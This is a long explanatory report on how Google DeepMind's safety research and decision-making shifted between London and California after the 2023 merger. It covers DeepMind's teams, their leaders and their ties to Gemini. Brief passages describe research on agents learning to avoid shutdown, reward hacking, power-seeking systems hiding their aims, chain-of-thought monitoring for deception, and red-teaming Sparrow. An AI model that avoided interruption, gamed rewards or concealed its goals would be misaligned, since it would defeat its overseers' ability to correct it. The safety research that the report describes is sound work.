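# Google DeepMind's safety leadership in London and California since 2023

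## DeepMind, Google Brain and their safety work before 2023

Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Gemini, Google's family of frontier AI models. Google created it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought nine years earlier, with Google Brain, its own AI research team, based mainly in California. The laboratory also employs many of the people at Google who study the dangers of advanced AI, and before the merger the best known of them worked in London. Much has since moved to California. The laboratory appointed a head of AI safety from Berkeley, and day-to-day control of the laboratory passed to Mountain View in August 2026. A month later, Google announced that about 90 people who test its models for risks would join the division that handles policy and lobbying. Whether Google still makes its main safety decisions in London depends partly on how many it made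 there before the merger, which was fewer than people sometimes suppose.

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not want. Alignment research is a narrower field that aims to make systems do what their designers intend, even when the systems become too capable for the designers to check their work. Much of DeepMind's research in this area concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

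### A London company with a Californian owner

Demis Hassabis, a Londoner who had been a chess prodigy, a games designer and a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the Economist's magazine 1843, is the fullest early account of who controlled the company. It drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Hassabis first mentioned the company in public at a conference on San Francisco Bay, where he hoped for a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

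Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson and about $500 million according to others. Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook, in part because Google was willing to accept DeepMind's ethical limits on the use of its technology. He also insisted that the company stay in London and run as a separate entity. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built. All three founders reportedly sat on the board.

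If that account is right, the founders had secured an unusual contractual veto over their parent company. But the account rests on unnamed sources. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither it nor Alphabet, the holding company that Google set up above itself in 2015, has published what legal power DeepMind had. The agreement as described also covered a technology that did not yet exist. Day to day, Hassabis's independence depended on favourable publicity, the sympathy of Google's co-founder Larry Page, and the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to a rival. It also depended on Alphabet's money. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million.

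DeepMind's health care work gave an early sign of how far this independence went. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health to make a warning system for British hospitals, along with a panel of outsiders to review how the division handled patients' data. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and took over the hospital product, and the review panel ended. The reorganisation moved both the work and its oversight to Google without anyone having to break an agreement.

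DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for an independent legal structure that would keep any single corporation from controlling the lab's AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Alphabet had ended the talks without granting it. When asked about this in an interview shortly before the merger, Hassabis did not deny that DeepMind had tried, but played down any suggestion that the existing structure was unsafe. He would not confirm that the Ethics Board existed, saying the matter was confidential.

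DeepMind reviewed its own experiments rather than leaving the decisions to Google's managers in California. Its ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee, had members from all areas of the company, and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was the chair. Disagreements went to DeepMind's executives for a final decision. In one publicly known case, in early 2022, the committee discussed whether to publish Chinchilla, a result showing that developers were training many leading language models inefficiently and how they could get more capability from the same computing power. The committee considered whether publishing would help less careful firms release stronger models without safeguards. DeepMind published the result, and Hassabis gave as one reason that other people already knew of the effect.

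### Safety research in London from 2016

DeepMind has had a team for AGI safety since 2016. Business Insider reported the arrival of three early members, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, but could not establish when the group had formed. DeepMind did some of its first safety work with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival, and the two held monthly safety seminars together. The institute's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau worked together on "safely interruptible agents". A machine that learns from rewards usually collects none while switched off, so it may learn to stay away from the switch. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which interruptions would not distort what the machine learns. Q-learning, a standard method, already meets them because it values each action as though the best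 available action will follow, whatever the operator forces the machine to do next.

An undated company page, DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*, divides the technical work into specification (stating correctly what the system is for), robustness (keeping it safe under conditions its makers did not foresee) and assurance (being able to monitor and control it once it runs). The page also lists Google, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute as collaborators. The collaboration with OpenAI, in San Francisco, produced one of DeepMind's most consequential pieces of safety research, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict the answers, and the robot trained on those predictions. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough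 to teach it a backflip. Developers later used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn raw language models into chatbots.

By 2022 the work had grown into a unit called Technical AGI Safety, which included an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team. One member estimated that the two teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff in total. That year's recruits had to live in London or move there.

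Roughly, the Alignment Team generated approaches and the Scalable Alignment Team made them work on the largest models. Rohin Shah, who had joined in late 2020, led the Alignment Team. It ran many small projects at once, and its members relied more on argument than on large experiments to judge whether a technique could plausibly work on far more capable systems. This was quicker but gave them less evidence with which to correct mistakes. To start a project, a researcher had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and find enough colleagues willing to join.

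Geoffrey Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, which had fewer projects and ran them on the strongest models available. It started from the usual way of making a chatbot, which is to train a model to predict text and then adjust it according to human raters' judgements. This can fail because the raters miss subtle errors, because they can't see the model's real reasoning, or because a model that reasons well in training goes wrong in a new situation. The team worked on helping raters, making the model's explanations match its actual reasoning, and deliberately searching for rare failures ("red-teaming"). It considered none of these sufficient alone. For instance, helping raters is of little use if the model's explanations are made up afterwards, and a fully accurate record of its reasoning might be too long for anyone to read.

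One proposal for helping the raters was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge can spot a flaw more easily when an opponent points it out. Irving, who had earlier worked at Google Brain, developed the idea with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018, before he came to London. The team also contributed to Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in September 2022. Raters compared Sparrow's answers and tried to trick it into breaking a list of rules. After Sparrow's training, they succeeded in 8 percent of attempts. DeepMind was still considering a limited private test of Sparrow when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

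The clearest account of the two teams just before the merger is a set of slides by Krakovna and Shah (2023), *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. They expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, and they thought catastrophe would most likely result from a combination of specification gaming, in which a system exploits a gap between the stated objective and the intended one, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended goal in other situations. Either could produce a system that seeks power and hides that it is doing so. Krakovna and Shah divided the work on preventing this into building the parts of an aligned system, which Irving's team mostly did, and detecting dangerous properties. In detection, Mary Phuong led tests of models' capabilities, and Vladimir Mikulik led interpretability, the attempt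 to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

According to a disclaimer in the slides, they present the alignment team's views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed. The people who knew most about the risk could say publicly how they thought AGI might go wrong, but they could not commit their employer to a plan.

Other teams handled questions about society and policy. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) announced a group of ethicists and policy researchers, on the principle that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of what they make. The company later added a Strategy and Governance team under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had built up research on AI governance at Oxford. His team shared the work on capability tests with Shah's team, and the technical leaders wanted close links between governance and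 technical work so that rules for AI and methods for aligning it could be designed together. Before 2023, the ethics, governance and alignment teams were separate but reported to the same management in London.

### Google Brain's research in California

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project of Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, and grew into the main AI group within Google's research division. It is probably best known for the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which its researchers published in 2017 with colleagues elsewhere at Google. Brain had offices in several cities, but its centre was Mountain View, Google's headquarters.

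Google Brain's researchers helped to found the field DeepMind's safety team was entering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, came largely out of Brain, with co-authors from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It restated mostly philosophical worries about AI as five problems an engineer could work on. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention the vase (a side effect). It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). It might need more supervision than any person has time to give, do damage while trying out new methods, or misbehave in a building unlike the ones where it trained. These problems overlap with the London agenda of 2022, since the supervision problem is more or less what Irving's team was set up to solve.

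Google's Californian researchers also did much of the early work on robustness. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google in Mountain View, changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Olah and others at Brain devised ways to show what individual parts of a neural network respond to, a precursor to the interpretability research that Mikulik's group took up in London. Been Kim's group at Brain measured how much a classifier relies on a concept that people understand, such as stripes when it recognises a zebra.

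Brain seems not to have had a standing team for the dangers of AGI. Its safety research came from individuals and small groups, most of them concerned with failures of existing systems, and some of the people most interested in longer-term risks left. Amodei went to OpenAI in 2016 and Olah in 2018, and both co-founded Anthropic in 2021. London was distinctive in keeping a team going under one management for seven years, but it would be wrong to say that London invented AGI safety and California later took it over.

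### Three meanings of "where a decision is made"

Saying that a company makes its safety decisions in London, or in California, can mean at least three things:

1. The people who do the informing work sit there. They run the tests, develop the safeguards and write the recommendation.
2. The person who can say yes or no sits there.
3. That person's reporting line ends there, in the office of whoever can overrule or replace them.

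The people who test a model, decide whether to release it and have the power to stop the release can easily be in different cities. In an invented example, a company wants to release a model that can plan chemical syntheses. A team in Edinburgh tests it for three weeks and recommends a delay. The head of products, in Seattle, reads the recommendation but releases the model anyway, with an extra filter. The chief executive in New York, to whom the head of products answers, could have stopped the release and chose not to. Someone could truthfully name any of the three cities as the place where the company decided.

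Which answer matters most depends on the circumstances. If everyone agrees, the testers have more influence than an organisation chart suggests, since executives rarely know anything about a model's dangers that the testers have not told them. In a dispute, the person who can say no matters most. If that person is blocking something the parent company badly wants, the outcome depends on who is at the end of the reporting line.

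In 2022, the work that informed decisions about DeepMind's own research and the power to make those decisions were both in London, as the Chinchilla case illustrates. DeepMind had ultimately reported to Mountain View since 2014, and the failure of the talks in 2021 meant that this would continue. At Google Brain, the informing work, the decision-making power and the reporting line were all mainly in California. It is hard to tell how much authority Mountain View had over DeepMind in practice, because no open conflict over safety had tested it. Asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's disagreed, Ibrahim said only that the issue had not yet come up.

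## How the 2023 merger tied safety work to Gemini

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that he was merging DeepMind with Google Research's Brain team and putting Demis Hassabis in charge. The rest of Google Research stayed outside the merger and continued its work on privacy, quantum computing, responsible AI and other areas under James Manyika, a senior vice president. In *Google DeepMind*, the published version of the announcement, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and that pooling the two groups' people and computing power would speed up progress.

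In a note to his staff the same day, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis argued that building general AI safely means solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, which would take faster work, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. This is a better argument for speed than for safety, because a laboratory that decides faster does not necessarily decide more carefully. Neither he nor Pichai named anyone to lead safety work.

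The competitive reason for the merger is easier to see. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months before, and Google had two groups building large language models separately. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, helped steer Brain's PaLM models, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. In a 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean recalled writing a half-page memo that called it silly to split ideas and computing power. Hassabis gave Fortune much the same explanation for *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2026), saying that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He also seems to have thought of the competition as a fight. "This is wartime," he told his biographer Mallaby some five months after ChatGPT caught on, in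 a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong.

Alphabet was already starting to treat DeepMind as part of its main business. In February 2023, the company said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate effect on its results, and would include it in corporate costs instead (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

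### The leaders and where they worked

Dean became Google's chief scientist, which Pichai called an elevated role. Dean served both Google DeepMind and Google Research and took charge of the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text) that became Gemini. But two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Although he headed the merged laboratory's first big project, he reported to Pichai and not to Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive.

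The memos listed the leaders' titles but not their cities, and most of the evidence about where the leaders worked comes from later. In an August 2026 Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai wrote that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind research leader, had moved from London to Mountain View the year before. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described Hassabis as based in London. In the 2026 interview, held in a Google building in Mountain View, Dean indicated that he worked there when he spoke of large teams "in London and here".

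| Leader | Role in the April 2023 announcement | Base at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive | Probably London, where Nolan placed him in August 2026 |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist, heading the multimodal models | Probably California, from his remark in 2026 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Leader of a new Scientific Board | London until 2025, according to Cai |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Member of the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu | Not stated |
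| Eli Collins | Vice president of product | Not stated |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind co-founder, helping to choose the Scientific Board | Not stated |

The Scientific Board was to have members from both old organisations and oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Legg were to choose its members together.

### One model, built on two continents

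Google first mentioned Gemini in public in May 2023, while the model was still in training, and released it that December. In May 2024, Google named Dean and Vinyals as its co-technical leads and explained that the name, Latin for "twins", refers to the old Brain and DeepMind teams. A news report from August 2023, quoted in *Google DeepMind Gemini*, had named Kavukcuoglu as a third leader. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, returned to Google in 2024 and became another co-lead.

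Gemini's leadership spanned the Atlantic in 2023, though the strongest evidence for this is Kavukcuoglu's presence in London. Vinyals's location is less clear. He had joined Brain in California a decade earlier and later moved to DeepMind, but published accounts of Gemini's first months mention his old team and not his city. The 2026 interview doesn't settle where he was based, because all four men were in the same building for it. None of the three co-technical leads is still at Google. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, and Dean and Vinyals left together that August to found a company, as The Next Web reported in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

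Dean admitted that the arrangement was awkward. London is eight hours ahead of California, so when an engineer in Mountain View starts work at nine, it is five in the afternoon in London. He thought the teams had dealt with this well.

### What this meant for safety research

Before the merger, DeepMind's safety researchers could work on models that the London company had built itself, such as Sparrow, the rule-following chatbot adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Sparrow was not part of a product, so an experiment could make it worse without harming one. After the merger, the strongest model was Gemini, and the people training it were also preparing it for release.

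How much this mattered to a researcher depended on the access their work required. Someone testing whether a finished model gives dangerous advice can use the same text box as any user. Testing for dangerous abilities before release requires access to unfinished versions of the model, early enough to act on the results. Interpretability researchers need the model's internal numbers, which companies guard closely. Anyone who wants to make the model itself safer has to get a method into its training.

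That last kind of work most often depends on the co-leads. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher in London had an improved version of debate, Irving's method for helping human raters. The researcher could try it on a small model, or on a copy of Gemini if someone provided one and the chips to run it. But for the method to change the Gemini that people use, those in charge of training would have to include it in the next version, where it would compete for computing time with work meant to improve Gemini's coding or conversation. It would also have to be ready by that version's deadline. The researcher's own manager in London could not approve any of this alone.

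The 2023 memos set out no procedure for such requests and reserved no computing power for safety work. Kavukcuoglu seems to have controlled the resources. The Information reported in 2025 that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin messaged him when he wanted chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved. Two of Cai's sources blamed Gemini's later weakness at coding partly on limited computing capacity and on disagreements among the project's many leaders. If coding could lose out in that competition despite its commercial importance to Google, so could a safety experiment with no product behind it. Three of the sources also said that staff under some of the leaders who left in August 2026 had a rare degree of freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini.

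The merger gave safety researchers less freedom but more potential influence, and for some the gain may have outweighed the loss. Sparrow never became a product, but a safety method that Gemini's developers adopted would affect a model that Google was putting into its search engine, office software and phones. The researchers who had written in early 2023 that AGI would probably come from scaled-up versions of existing models now worked in the organisation that was scaling them up with Google's full computing power. By their own theory of where the danger lay, this was where they ought to have been.

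### Model building and the Gemini app move in

After the 2023 merger, some teams in Google Research kept training their own models until April 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all such work would move into Google DeepMind. He wanted to concentrate compute-intensive model building in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of contact for models. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, machine learning theory and applied science. Its Responsible AI teams moved to Google DeepMind in the same reorganisation.

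In 2022, safety researchers could study large models in at least two parts of the company, which had different managers and priorities, but from April 2024 they could do so in only one. This change also made safeguards simpler to apply, because a safeguard that Google DeepMind built into its models would reach the products made with them, and no other research group at Google was building large models without it.

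The second step came on 17 October 2024, when Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, moved the team behind the Gemini app, Google's public chatbot, to Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The team, led by Sissie Hsiao, had belonged to Knowledge and Information, the division that also runs Search and advertising. Pichai expected the move to improve the flow of feedback, get new models into the app faster and make "post-training" more efficient.

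Safety and product work are hardest to separate in post-training, when developers use examples and human ratings to train a text-predicting model to answer helpfully and in a suitable tone, and to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The same examples and ratings can affect both helpfulness and refusals, so a model trained to refuse more may annoy users who ask harmless questions, and one trained to please users may refuse too little. After October 2024, the people who adjusted Gemini were in the same organisation as the people whose app depended on its popularity. The stated purpose of bringing them together was to release models sooner.

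The laboratory continued to absorb teams, including the developers of AI Studio and the Gemini API, through which outside programmers use the models, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*. The Information reported that by September 2025 Hassabis oversaw about 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier.

### Whether London gained control or lost it

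The merger gave London the stronger position on the organisation chart. Hassabis, who had spent years trying to loosen Google's hold on DeepMind, now ran Google's main AI effort. In *Demis Hassabis*, ITPro predicted that he would shape Google's AI policy and strategy more fully than before. Kavukcuoglu led the Scientific Board from London, and Ghahramani, who had led Brain, now reported to him. Dean gave up his large teams. Both transfers in 2024 moved people into Hassabis's division from those of other executives. He also seems to have used his position. Cai recalls that an earlier Reuters investigation found he had worked against some efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

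The case for the opposite view begins with the merged laboratory's priorities. Fortune (2025) described its AI work as focused "almost squarely" on models that would keep pace with OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (June 2024) made the same point in its headline. According to a summary, PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, Bloomberg had interviewed about two dozen employees, and some researchers were frustrated by guidelines they felt had come from on high. Two people described growing fatigue from the pressure. This is decent evidence that researchers had lost some of their independence, but much weaker evidence that they had lost it to California, because "on high" could as easily mean Hassabis's office in London.

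It is also unclear how closely Hassabis directed Gemini. Two of Cai's sources said he handed management of the model to his deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who date his withdrawal to at least a year before August 2026, when he gave up day-to-day control. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, published with Pichai at that point, Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of Gemini "for a while". Delegating to Kavukcuoglu did not in itself reduce London's role, because he was also there for the first two years. He moved to Mountain View in 2025, and a source told Cai that some leaders in London then had less influence on Gemini's technical direction.

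A third piece of evidence, the wording of the 2023 memo, is weak. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* noticed that Hassabis had written "Sundar is announcing" and suspected that Hassabis had not chosen the merger, but allowed that this might be reading too much into it. It probably was, since Hassabis's other statements don't sound as if headquarters had forced him into a race. On the first day, he asked his staff to move faster, and in February 2026 he spoke approvingly to Fortune about recovering Google's old "shipping culture" and its willingness to take calculated risks.

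London's control and California's schedule did not entirely conflict. Hassabis had real authority over the merged laboratory, and he used it to pursue a timetable that he and Pichai both wanted. A safety researcher in London who needed three more weeks with an unfinished model would have had to argue against that timetable whichever city it came from. The merger removed the option of doing the work on a separate model, where three more weeks would not have affected Google's schedule.

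At its developer conference in May 2026, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for the following month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Engineers told Nolan that the company had put too little effort into coding, and Cai's sources said the model trailed its rivals in internal tests. Neither reporter mentions a safety concern as a cause.

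## The AI Safety and Alignment organisation and its leaders

In February 2024, ten months after the merger, Google DeepMind announced a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment and chose Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to run it. Within six months Dragan headed both the research on AGI that had developed in London and the team that trained Gemini to behave safely.

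### The announcement of February 2024

The new organisation was to build safeguards into Google's existing Gemini models and those in development. According to Innovation Village, a technology news site, the first priorities were to prevent misleading medical advice, protect children and avoid making bias and injustice worse. The organisation would also have a new team for the dangers of AGI, much like one OpenAI had set up the year before. Google did not say how many people it would hire.

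Dragan had been a staff research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and much of her academic work was about machines that interact with people. Underline's undated speaker profile, *Anca Dragan*, lists inverse reinforcement learning among her subjects. This means working out what someone wants from what they do. For example, a driver who slows down and leaves a gap probably wants to let another car in. Alignment researchers face a similar problem, because designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so the system has to infer the rest.

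Innovation Village reported that Dragan would keep her Berkeley post. In the speaker profile, she describes herself as on leave from it to head AI Safety and Alignment. Both can be true, since a professor on leave keeps her post, but leave would not require her to be in California as weekly teaching would.

The AGI team was to work alongside Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment team in London. Google seems never to have explained publicly why it wanted two teams for such similar work. That same month, the British government's AI Safety Institute announced that Irving was joining it, and UKTN (2024) mentioned the move when covering Google's reorganisation that April. His departure is one possible reason for the new team, but nobody has shown that either prompted the other.

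### How the London teams became ASAT

By August Google DeepMind was presenting a single team, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described it as the laboratory's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk. The team had evolved from the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams in London. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan did not explain what had happened to the separate AGI team announced in February. If that team ever had its own staff and managers, it had them for six months at most.

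ASAT kept much of the London teams' way of working. Rohin Shah, who had led the Alignment Team, became one of ASAT's leaders. In February 2025, people in most of ASAT still needed only a manager's agreement and willing colleagues to start a project.

The team also kept working on Irving's debate method. Its 2024 experiments used existing language models as debaters and judges, without training them for the task. In theory, a judge who lacks some of the debaters' information should do about as well after hearing a debate as after receiving that information, but the judges in the experiments did significantly worse. When debaters and judge had the same information, weak judges gained nothing from the debate. The researchers thought the debaters argued quite well but the models were poor at judging, so they planned to train better judges first. Two years later, debate still took up most of the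 effort in this line of research, but the team had not published its newer experiments.

The leadership was less stable. Of the four people who led teams or research groups in London's alignment work just before the merger, two had left by July 2025. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) lists Vladimir Mikulik, who had led interpretability, as working at Anthropic. Shah and Mary Phuong, who had led the capability tests, were still at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda now leads the interpretability team.

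### The three parts of the organisation

The August 2024 post divided Dragan's organisation into ASAT, Gemini Safety and a group called Voices of All in Alignment.

ASAT was divided into AGI Alignment, which developed ways to supervise and understand advanced systems, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for responding to those capabilities. A member told a commenter that the teams had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted.

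ASAT depends on other parts of the laboratory for its resources. *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, the team's recruitment notice, lists access to frontier models, information about how colleagues produced them, and substantial computing power (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). Shah wrote in February 2025 that a shortage of computing power was holding back none of ASAT's projects and that extra people would help far more, although safety researchers might have expected to lose the competition for chips after the merger. He was recruiting at the time, which gave him a reason to be encouraging, but a recruit would soon have discovered any serious shortage.

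AGI Alignment passes on methods and evidence, such as its work on "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second program can check this text for signs of deception. Many researchers had thought such monitoring nearly useless because the written reasoning often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. The team argued that this mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. When a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing out its steps, the text has to contain at least some of the information a monitor needs.

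This argument is central to the paper by Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, believe that their own team's work helped to produce a tentative agreement in the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. They are also preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

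Frontier Safety passes on test results and rules. By August 2024 it had run its evaluations on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, a smaller model that Google released for others to download. Its members were proud that a small team had led the strategy for the whole of Google. In 2024 ASAT did much of this work itself, but its share had shrunk by July 2026, when the work was, as Shah and Farquhar put it, "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". Spreading the work probably gave the policy more force, since a product division is more likely to follow rules that its own staff help to apply.

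Gemini Safety trains the current models. The team is accountable for the "safety and fairness behavior" of the latest Gemini models, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026), a job notice from May. Its methods include automated red-teaming, in which software searches for requests that make the model misbehave. The team produces a version of Gemini that handles such requests better. It works with ASAT and with the organisation responsible for Gemini's post-training, according to Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*.

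In an undated notice, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, Google DeepMind advertised for someone to manage the schedule of every safety initiative, from Gemini's training and testing to ASAT's long-term research. The job is in the management team for post-training and alignment. This makes it easier to fit a safety method into Gemini's timetable, but it also puts the coordinator among colleagues who are trying to keep to that timetable.

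Google has published very little about Voices of All in Alignment. The group works on what the 2024 post calls value and viewpoint pluralism. People disagree about what makes a good answer on subjects such as assisted dying, and a model trained on the average of their ratings might satisfy only the majority. A method for representing several views would presumably be used to train Gemini, but Google has not described how the group passes on its work.

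The member who answered questions under the 2024 post said there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety. Several ASAT projects were meant to produce safeguards for immediate use. Alex Turner, for example, was working on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers while it runs.

### ASAT moves closer to Gemini

In 2024 the same member of ASAT thought the team should do some work on present-day safeguards, but not make them its main focus. The member thought most of that work had little to do with a system that pursues the wrong goals, and guessed that doing only that work would make research on AGI safety about ten times slower.

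By July 2026 the team had shifted its work considerably towards current models. Shah and Farquhar wrote that they had previously avoided Gemini's immediate priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. They now thought current models were probably similar to the ones that would speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models might carry over. They also wanted to be prepared in case the next few versions of Gemini did that research themselves. In a new area, Deep Alignment, the team looks for methods likely to work on future systems, then works with Gemini's developers to apply them. One of the area's first studies examined how different stages of post-training affect Gemini's safety and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, was especially important.

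ASAT's interpretability researchers worked on probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside a model to estimate whether, say, a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. They helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse. The change was complex because it affected many parts of the system that runs the model for users. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with making Google start on such measures well before it needed them.

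In December 2025, Shah explained the difficulty to Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Google has to produce one set of model weights (the numbers that determine how Gemini behaves) that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including safety, following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few changes for safety at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem.

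Shah advised people who want AI companies to do more about safety to think of the companies as "apathetic", although he thinks they do care. He said anyone proposing a safety measure should set out exactly what to do and show that it will not harm the other requirements. Similar advice seems to apply to his own staff, since he said ASAT now found it harder to implement good ideas than to come up with them.

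### The leaders named in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 and again in February 2025, ASAT listed its leaders as Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor, a senior leader who backs the team at the top of the company but doesn't manage it day to day. Dafoe had led DeepMind's Strategy and Governance team before the merger. Stanford Law School's undated speaker page, *David Orr*, gives Orr's title as director of engineering for AI Safety and Alignment.

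| Leader | Role in 2024 and 2025 | Reporting line | Base | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Head of AI Safety and Alignment, and member of ASAT's leadership team | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Rohin Shah | Member of ASAT's leadership team, and its research lead | ASAT is part of Dragan's organisation; direct manager not public | Not public | Described as ASAT's leader in July 2026, with no one else named |
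| Allan Dafoe | Member of ASAT's leadership team | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Dave Orr | Member of ASAT's leadership team, and director of engineering | Not public | Not public | Left for Anthropic by September 2025 |
| Shane Legg | Executive sponsor of ASAT | Not public | Not public | None known in this role |

The public record does not show where these leaders are based. Shah led a team in London in 2022 and Dragan holds a post at Berkeley, but neither fact establishes where they have worked since 2024. The author lists on their papers give an employer but no city. All five leaders appear under Google DeepMind's name in its April 2025 technical safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

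Orr is the only one who has clearly left. That plan still listed him at Google DeepMind, but by September 2025 a commenter on the recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* had recalled working with him "while he was at GDM" (Google DeepMind). In an undated profile, Orr describes himself as Anthropic's Safeguards lead.

It is harder to tell whether the rest of the leadership changed. In the July 2026 recruitment notice, Farquhar and Shah describe ASAT as "led by Rohin Shah" and do not mention Dragan or Dafoe. There may have been a reorganisation, or Farquhar and Shah may simply have left out the wider leadership team. By September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, an essay site started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, had published Dragan and Shah's joint case for keeping AI reasoning readable. The essay shows that they were still working together,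 but the site gives no job titles, so it is unclear who reported to whom.

### Who sets the research agenda

In February 2025 Shah guessed that his views drove roughly half of ASAT's decisions about what to prioritise, though he called the number "completely made up". His influence came from his formal authority, from persuading colleagues and from their deference to him.

Team members mostly chose their own topics, but they had to convince Shah that a project could plausibly make AI safer. He favoured research that Google would eventually want to use itself, and research that needed a large laboratory's models, computing power or confidential knowledge. If someone proposed important work that fit neither category, he was more likely to suggest doing it with outside collaborators.

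Frontier Safety assigned more of its tasks directly. Arthur Conmy ran a small applied interpretability group within Nanda's team. He discussed its direction with Nanda and Shah but usually made the final decision.

Dragan's share of these decisions is not public. Someone in her position would normally influence budgets, appointments and the balance between long-term research and work on the current Gemini, and would argue the organisation's case to senior executives. She also takes part in the research. She is the last of 30 authors on the plan by Shah and colleagues, a position that often goes to a senior researcher in this field.

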